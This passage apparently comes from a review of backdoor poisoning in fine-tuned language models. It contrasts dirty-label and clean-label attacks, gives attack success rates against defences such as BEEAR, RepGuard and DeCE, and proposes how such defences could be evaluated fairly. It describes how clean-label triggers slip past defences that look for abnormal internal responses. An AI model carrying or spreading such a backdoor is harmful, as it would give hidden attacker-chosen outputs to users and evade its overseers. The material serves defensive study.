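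In AG News, one of the datasets, the model classifies news stories by topic. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify any story containing a trigger as sport. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to stories about politics and relabels them as sport. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to sports stories and leaves their correct labels unchanged. The model can still learn to associate the trigger with sport and misclassify a political story that contains it.

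These are the ASRs for Qwen2.5-7B on AG News with a rare-word trigger, in per cent:

| Defence | Dirty-label attack | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.9 |
| BEEAR | 7.4 | 86.5 |
| CROW | 8.9 | 85.8 |
| RepGuard | 88.6 | 18.7 |
| DeCE | 48.6 | 54.1 |

BEEAR repairs a model by training it to resist changes to its internal states like those a trigger would cause. It nearly stops the dirty-label attack but does little against the clean-label one. RepGuard, which separates features inside the model, nearly stops the clean-label attack but does little against the dirty-label one. DeCE changes the training loss and helps somewhat against both attacks. The pattern held for all three models.

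(The undefended rates above are Qwen's own. The paper's comparison repeats Gemma's undefended rates for all three models, which makes little difference here but more elsewhere. On a dataset of harmful requests, for instance, RepGuard left an ASR of 80.4% on Llama with a dirty-label rare-word attack, and the comparison gives 82.4% as the starting point. Llama's own undefended rate was 61.2%.)

To explain the pattern, the researchers looked inside the models. They ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger, and measured how much each model preferred the attacker's label to the correct one. Call this margin $g$. The first letter below stands for the model, clean (C) or poisoned (P), and the second for the input, clean (C) or triggered (T). The part of the change that needs both the poison and the trigger is

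$$I = (g_{PT} - g_{PC}) - (g_{CT} - g_{CC})$$

For a dirty-label attack with a phrase trigger, the margin rose by 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, which left 18.2 for $I$.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find which features favoured the attacker's label. One feature in a dirty-label model had an average activity of 0.4 or 0.5 in three of the four conditions, but 14.1 when the poisoned model saw the trigger. Features like this, which become active only when a poisoned model sees the trigger, were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings. In all 27 clean-label settings, the most common type also took part in the model's normal work.

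This makes sense given how the two attacks train the model. When a political story is labelled "sport", only the trigger can explain the label, so the model has to learn a separate response to the trigger. If the trigger is instead added to a real sports story, it is just one of many signs of sport. Defences such as BEEAR and CROW look for a separate, abnormal response, which is slight in the second case.

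The researchers reset the most suspicious features to the values they would have in a clean model. When the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 15.4% or less in every setting, for both kinds of attack, and hardly affected clean accuracy, so the features do matter to the backdoor. The researchers' explanation of why each defence fails is less well supported. They group DeCE with RepGuard as better suited to clean-label attacks, but on all three models DeCE left a slightly higher average ASR for clean-label attacks than for dirty-label ones.

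None of this directly tests ConfGuard, because a topic label is far too short for its counter. A clean-label attack with a long fixed target would need questions that the target answers correctly, such as requests to run one particular installation script. The model might then become nearly certain of that command whenever it wrote it, and ConfGuard would raise an alarm for legitimate requests as well as attacks.

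### What a sound comparison would look like

BackdoorLLM would be a reasonable starting point, since its attacks are public and several defences already have scores on it. Testers should combine each trigger with a long fixed string, a short one and a behaviour with no fixed wording, at several poisoning rates, and include clean-label attacks. Before running any defence, they should report every model's ASR with and without the trigger. Min and colleagues found two models that gave backdoor-like answers to clean inputs. They left both out of their headline averages, but also reported that including them raised the average ASR on Llama-3 from 4.2% to 9.4%.

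The test also needs models with no backdoor and an attacker who knows each defence. Chen and colleagues recommend checking merged models even if the models that went into them passed, so the test should include a few merged models.

Evaluators should set every detector's threshold on the same clean answers, using the same target false positive rate (FPR), and then test the detectors on different clean answers. ConfGuard's score could be the longest run of near-certain tokens in an answer, and CleanGen's the number of tokens it replaces. Evaluators should report the actual FPR beside the target, because the two can differ. Min and colleagues aimed for 10% and got between 12 and 16% in their backdoor tests. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports rates of 5.2 to 7.6% on clean models for a target of 5%.

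The main result would then be the true positive rate (TPR) at that fixed FPR. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* uses TPR at an FPR of 5% as a measure of practical usefulness. This is better than using a single arbitrary threshold, but 5% is too high where triggers are rare, and the test had only 100 clean samples. A stricter comparison would use FPRs of 1% and 0.1%. At 0.1%, 10,000 clean answers would give about ten false alarms, enough to place the true FPR between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

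Testers can keep measuring TPR and FPR on equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, as long as they convert the results to realistic trigger frequencies, as in the earlier example with one attack in 10,000 queries. Some triggers are much more common than that. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes tests with three trigger words that appear in ordinary coding instructions: "please" (0.1% of instructions), "given" (23%) and "function" (15%).

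The answers should be as long as those in real use, many of them at least 1,000 tokens, with the target sometimes at the start and sometimes near the end. They should include code, quotations, structured data and written-out reasoning, which are the most predictable kinds of ordinary text. For agents, the test should cover the whole task, because the probability signal was weak in the agent study described earlier.

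Defences that repair should be scored on how well they repair. A detector can be compared with them on attack success rate (ASR) if the service blocks every answer the detector flags. Min and colleagues scored their monitor this way, which let them compare it directly with CleanGen. On Llama-3, the ASR was 1.3% with CleanGen and 4.2% with their monitor, which also blocked 12.5% of clean inputs.

A test can also use one scale to compare how much different defences harm performance on clean inputs, by using tasks with checkable answers and counting a blocked answer as wrong. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of programming problems. A monitor that blocks 5% of both its right and wrong answers lowers the score to 76%. A repair method that makes one in 50 of its correct answers wrong lowers it to 78.4%.
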